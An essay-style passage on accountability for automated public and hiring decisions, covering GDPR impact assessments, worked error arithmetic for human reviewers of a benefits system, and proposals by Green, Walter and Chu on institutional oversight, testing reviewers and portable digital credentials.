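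The GDPR gives outsiders a small role. An impact assessment is supposed to be a conversation between the organisation, the regulator and affected people or their representatives, but according to *Binary Governance*, organisations mostly use it internally or at most discuss it with regulators. Individual rights therefore also help outsiders scrutinise automated decisions, because journalists and campaign groups can collect the answers that many people receive and work out how the whole system behaves. Kaminski concedes that this is slow and expensive. The Uber complaint, for example, combined the experiences of 171 drivers and took six years to produce the ruling on automated decisions.

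A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2019), proposes using the impact assessment to connect the two parts. An organisation already has to describe its system and the risks for the assessment, so it could use the same work to produce "multi-layered explanations". The benefits office might publish what its system is for and how often it is wrong, tell local groups how refusal rates differ between districts, and give each claimant the reasons for her result. A claimant who was refused could then see whether her case was unusual or part of a pattern.

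One objection is that each part can become an excuse for neglecting the other. Lawmakers may accept weak tests because people can appeal, and the office may run a poor appeals service because its system passed the tests. Kaminski herself warns that the two parts will sometimes be in tension. The best protection is probably to make each produce evidence about the other, for instance by requiring the office to report every successful appeal to the inspector who checks its tests.

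The cost of hearings is another difficulty, and few people would want one for every automated decision. Mike (2026) suggests a legal threshold that would limit the number. Not being selected on one occasion would fall below it, while being flagged, downranked or penalised would fall above it, because that changes a person's standing and future opportunities. The distinction is useful for a platform that offers thousands of small jobs a day, but it works less well when a single refusal leaves someone without a home.

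Regulation can also change how much agency people have. *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency* (Pickering, Engen and Walland, 2017) suggests that regulation could increase agency by making people feel safer about using a system, or reduce it by limiting what the system can do for them. The paper presents these as hypotheses for a survey and reports no results.

### What happens when an office uses both

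Suppose a new rule requires every benefits office to test its system and repair the faults it finds, and that this cuts errors from 1,000 to 600 a year in each office that obeys. If a quarter of otherwise identical offices obey, the average is 900 errors a year. The quarter is an assumption, because compliance can be hard to measure. Even in New York, researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers that published nothing were breaking the law.

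If an office that obeys the rule also has a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong outputs, 360 of the 600 errors remain. If she also wrongly reverses 2% of the 9,400 correct outputs, she adds 188 errors, for a total of 548. If she reverses 5%, she adds 470, for a total of 830.

| Errors per office (illustrative) | No reviewer | Reviewer who reverses 2% of right outputs | Reviewer who reverses 5% of right outputs |
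|---|---|---|---|
| Office ignores the testing rule | 1,000 | 780 | 1,050 |
| Office obeys the testing rule | 600 | 548 | 830 |
| Average if a quarter of offices obey | 900 | 722 | 995 |

The rule alone removes 400 errors and the careful reviewer alone removes 220. Because the two measures overlap, together they remove 452 rather than 620. As before, a better system makes the reviewer's job harder.

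Less careful reviewers almost cancel out the benefit of the rule. With one in every office, the average is 995 errors, barely fewer than with neither the rule nor the reviewers. A government that introduced both and looked only at the total might decide that testing doesn't work, even though testing had prevented 400 errors in every office that did it and the reviewers had reintroduced most of them.

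A comparison can also unfairly favour reviewers if it assumes that every office hires a careful one but few offices follow the rule. Careful reviewers in every office, without the rule, bring the average to 780, and the rule alone would need 55% compliance to do as well. But if only a quarter of offices hired a careful reviewer and the rest hired nobody, the average would be 945, which is worse than the 900 achieved by the rule.

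The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as good at spotting the remaining errors as she was before. Tests tend to find common, repetitive faults, which may also be the ones a caseworker recognises most easily. If she caught only 30% of the remaining errors, an office that followed the rule would have 608 errors, slightly more than without her. An office should therefore measure again how well its reviewers spot errors whenever it improves its system.

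Limiting review to refusals still helps after the repairs. If the repairs reduce wrongful refusals to 360 and wrongful approvals to 240, the less careful reviewer would lower the total from 600 to 584 by reviewing only refusals, but would raise it to 830 by reviewing every decision.

Appeals matter most in offices that ignore the testing rule. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Suppose a third of these offices found the faulty database field through appeals, and repairing it prevented about 300 wrongful refusals a year in each. The average without reviewers would fall from 900 to 825. Affected people would have achieved part of the rule's purpose, but only after enough of them had gone without money and complained.

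### Institutional oversight

After surveying policies that require human oversight, Green proposed moving the main check from the reviewer to the institution. Under what he calls institutional oversight, a public body would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and show evidence that its reviewers can do their job. It couldn't start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved the plan.

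The body must first ask whether the algorithm should be used at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, he considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. A trustworthy algorithm must pass rigorous tests on the task in question, predict something that officials can measure properly, and be open to inspection. The standards are higher where mistakes do more harm.

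| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Smart Check would probably have belonged in the top right, because its labels were subjective and deciding whom to investigate takes judgement. An algorithm that checks whether a child is young enough for child benefit would be in the bottom left, where Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

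If the plan combines people with an algorithm, the body must show that the combination works. Green would begin with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeat them with the professionals who would use the system. After launch, the body would keep collecting data, for example on whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group, and would check whether staff still felt responsible for their decisions.

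For the approval stage, Green points to an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology has to publish a report on how it would use and control the technology and what the effects would be. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes. State and federal agencies could instead adapt the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they have responded. Courts often check whether agencies have followed these steps.

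This would let people ask, after something goes wrong, why the head of the office signed a report claiming that the caseworker would notice such errors, instead of asking why she didn't.

The most serious objection is that Green sets a high standard for algorithms and a low one for whatever they would replace. Suppose caseworkers deciding alone make 900 errors a year and the tested system would make 600. If the office delayed the system by a year to gather evidence, it would make 300 more errors. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping the present process unchanged, because the office can improve its work in other ways. That is true, but it may not do so. It would be fairer to require the office to publish the error rate of its present process next to that of the proposed one.

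Public approval can also be a formality. Councillors may lack the expertise to question a technical report, and people who claim benefits may be too few to influence a vote. Green describes the Cambridge procedure but doesn't say how often the council has refused a request. A Verfassungsblog post argues that freedom of information law is losing its effect on complex AI, partly because it covers only information that authorities already hold. Green's proposal for approval at a public meeting has an advantage here, because officials would have to write an explanation that residents couldn't otherwise request.

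Others have tried to give affected people a stronger role in the process. Writing for a coalition of 17 civil society organisations, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) call for public participation in the impact assessments the Act requires, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to give affected groups rights, including versions of a group right to contest a system. Such a right would have helped Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could only advise the city to stop.

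Institutional oversight also has a limited reach, since Green designed it for governments. A bank doesn't need a council's consent to buy a credit model, and public votes on every company's software would be impractical. A regulator could still adopt the first stage by requiring a lender to publish its reasons for using a model and its evidence on human reviewers.

### Testing reviewers before relying on them

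While the AI Act was still a draft, the economist Johannes Walter made a narrower proposal in *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023). He recommended that the Act require a test of human oversight in the pre-launch assessment for every high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test would compare outcomes with and without human oversight. If people failed to prevent harm or made it worse, the law should limit or prohibit their involvement.

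Walter cites examples of reviewers trusting automated systems too much and too little. British police assumed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly about three times as often as it did. American judges overruled risk scores in ways that sent more people to prison without improving public safety.

He also wants the tests to cover ways of helping reviewers. In an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average. Feedback on their past decisions did both. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. Walter reports in The Parliament Magazine that people who received an explanation and used an algorithm over several rounds still didn't learn to disregard its bad advice.

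Caseworkers in a benefits office get little feedback. Few people appeal, so a caseworker who confirms a wrongful refusal will usually hear nothing more about it. The office could provide feedback by discussing with caseworkers how they did on planted errors and rechecked files.

In his magazine article, Walter calls for randomised trials. The benefits office could take a set of old applications, have an independent panel establish the right answers, and randomly assign files to the system alone or to the system with a caseworker. Nobody would lose money because of the trial. A third group, in which caseworkers decide without the system, would make it much more useful.

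Suppose caseworkers alone get 9% of files wrong, the system alone 6%, and the two together 8.3%. The office could truthfully say that the system improved its caseworkers' decisions, even though the system would have made fewer mistakes without them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes this as the usual pattern when a system is better than the people using it. Joint decisions may be slightly better than human ones, but they tend to be less accurate than the AI's alone.

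Walter gives two answers to what the law should do after a failed test. In the policy brief he would restrict the human role, while in the article he says that a biased system shouldn't go into use in its current form if oversight can't prevent the bias. For the office in this example, the first answer means dropping the caseworkers and the second means dropping or rebuilding the system. The better choice depends on what kind of harm remains. Removing an ineffective reviewer makes sense if the system is accurate and fair on its own, but if it discriminates and nobody can reliably catch it, dropping or rebuilding the system makes more sense.

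Dropping the reviewer may also breach Article 22 of the GDPR, and a trial that counts errors can't measure the value of having a person listen. The office could let software decide routine claims under a law that authorises it, and guarantee a conversation with a caseworker to anyone whose claim the software refuses. The office would then offer human contact for its own sake and could stop pretending that it improves accuracy.

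A good test also needs a lot of files. With 100 correct outputs, a reviewer who wrongly reverses 2% would make two mistakes on average and one who wrongly reverses 5% would make five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, the averages are 20 and 50, which are much easier to tell apart, but reading that many files at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. Large agencies can spare the time. Small offices could pool their results if they used the same system and had similar staff, but this could hide one bad office among several good ones.

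The company that builds a system can't do all of this before selling it, because it doesn't know who the reviewers will be or how long they will get for each file. Walter attached the tests to the pre-launch assessment, which is mainly the provider's job. A sensible division would have the provider show that trained people can catch errors using its screens, and the deployer show that its own staff do. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require these tests, but an inspector could ask for them when a company claims its oversight is effective.

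Walter and Green both want evidence that human oversight works. Walter presents his proposal as an alternative to Green's and says Green wants to abandon oversight, but Green rejects simply removing it. They differ more over who decides. Walter would settle the question in a technical assessment, while Green would also put it to the public. An office could do both, since councillors can judge a plan better with the results of a trial.

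### Portable identities and negotiated terms

Chu instead asks what affected people would need in order to deal with a company on more equal terms. He proposes a shared digital infrastructure that no single company controls, and illustrates it with the example of someone applying for a job at a company that screens candidates with AI.

The applicant, her college and the company each have a decentralised identifier, a unique digital address that its owner creates and controls without a central authority. She asks the college for a digital diploma, called a verifiable credential, and keeps it in a digital wallet. She can add a government identity document and references from former employers. When she applies, her wallet sends the company a proof that the diploma is genuine. The company can check the proof mathematically without contacting the college, so the college doesn't learn where she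 has applied.

The job applicant also chooses what to disclose. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, as when a customer in a bar proves that she is old enough to drink without giving her date of birth. Chu suggests that the applicant could prove her qualifications this way while withholding sensitive details that might bias the screening system.

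The infrastructure would support regulation in a similar way. An authority would audit the company's system and issue a credential if the system passed. The company could show this credential to attract applicants, or an applicant could demand to see it before sending her data. With suitable encryption, even a campaign group could run an audit without seeing the underlying records.

Chu also wants people to negotiate the terms on which they deal with an AI service. Both sides would prove who they are, exchange machine-readable proposals, and then sign a contract that leaves a permanent record. Letting the user pick from several standard contracts or add an optional clause would often be enough. In his example, email providers would have to compete by offering better terms if people owned their addresses and could take them to another provider.

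Chu points out that someone who challenges a system needs an identity outside it. For example, an Uber driver whose account is blocked can't rely on that account to prove his work history, but he could support a complaint with signed records in his own digital wallet.

Bargaining is harder. A customer who dislikes one email provider's terms can switch to another, but a company with 200 applicants can reject the one who asks awkward questions about its software, and a benefits claimant has nowhere else to go. Chu acknowledges that users today have no practical power to negotiate, and he expects portability and standard choices to change that. They may in competitive consumer markets, but they don't give a jobseeker more employers to choose from.

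Even the right to withhold information can offer little protection. Suppose four applicants have grades of 90, 80, 70 and 60, and each can prove their grade or keep it private. If all stay silent, the employer assumes each has the average grade of 75, so the two best applicants have a reason to disclose. The employer then assumes an average of 65 for the other two, and the one with 70 discloses as well. The employer can now infer the last applicant's grade from her silence. Economists call this unravelling, and cheap, trustworthy credentials make it easier. The obvious remedy is a rule that forbids employers to ask for the information or to penalise people who don't supply it.

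Hiding sensitive data also keeps it from auditors, who need it, as the gaps in New York's audits showed. Chu's design would let applicants give their data to an independent auditor under encryption and keep it from the employer, but enough of them would have to agree to share it.

An audit certificate is only as good as the audit. Cryptography can prove who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but under New York's law a genuine certificate could belong to a tool with a very low impact ratio. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues more generally that accountability depends on legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, because these give organisations an incentive to behave well. Chu could accept this, since he expects public authorities to write the rules behind the certificates. His infrastructure would then make compliance easier to check, but responsible behaviour would depend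 mainly on the rules.

By 2026 governments had built some of the pieces. Chu had pointed to the EU's digital identity law, eIDAS, as an early example. A 2024 revision requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People will be able to prove single facts about themselves, and organisations that want data from a wallet must register what they intend to ask for and may not ask for more. Using a wallet is voluntary, and people without one must not be at a disadvantage in the job market. These protections address unequal bargaining power directly, and they come from legislation, not the technology. They govern what an employer may request through the wallet but give applicants no say in how a screening system scores them.

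Terms that software can read have a longer and less encouraging history. Do Not Track, a browser setting that let people ask websites not to follow them around the internet, failed because websites were free to ignore it and most did. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is technically similar and lets people ask companies not to sell or share their data, but California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to obey the signal and can fine those that don't. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to obey it.
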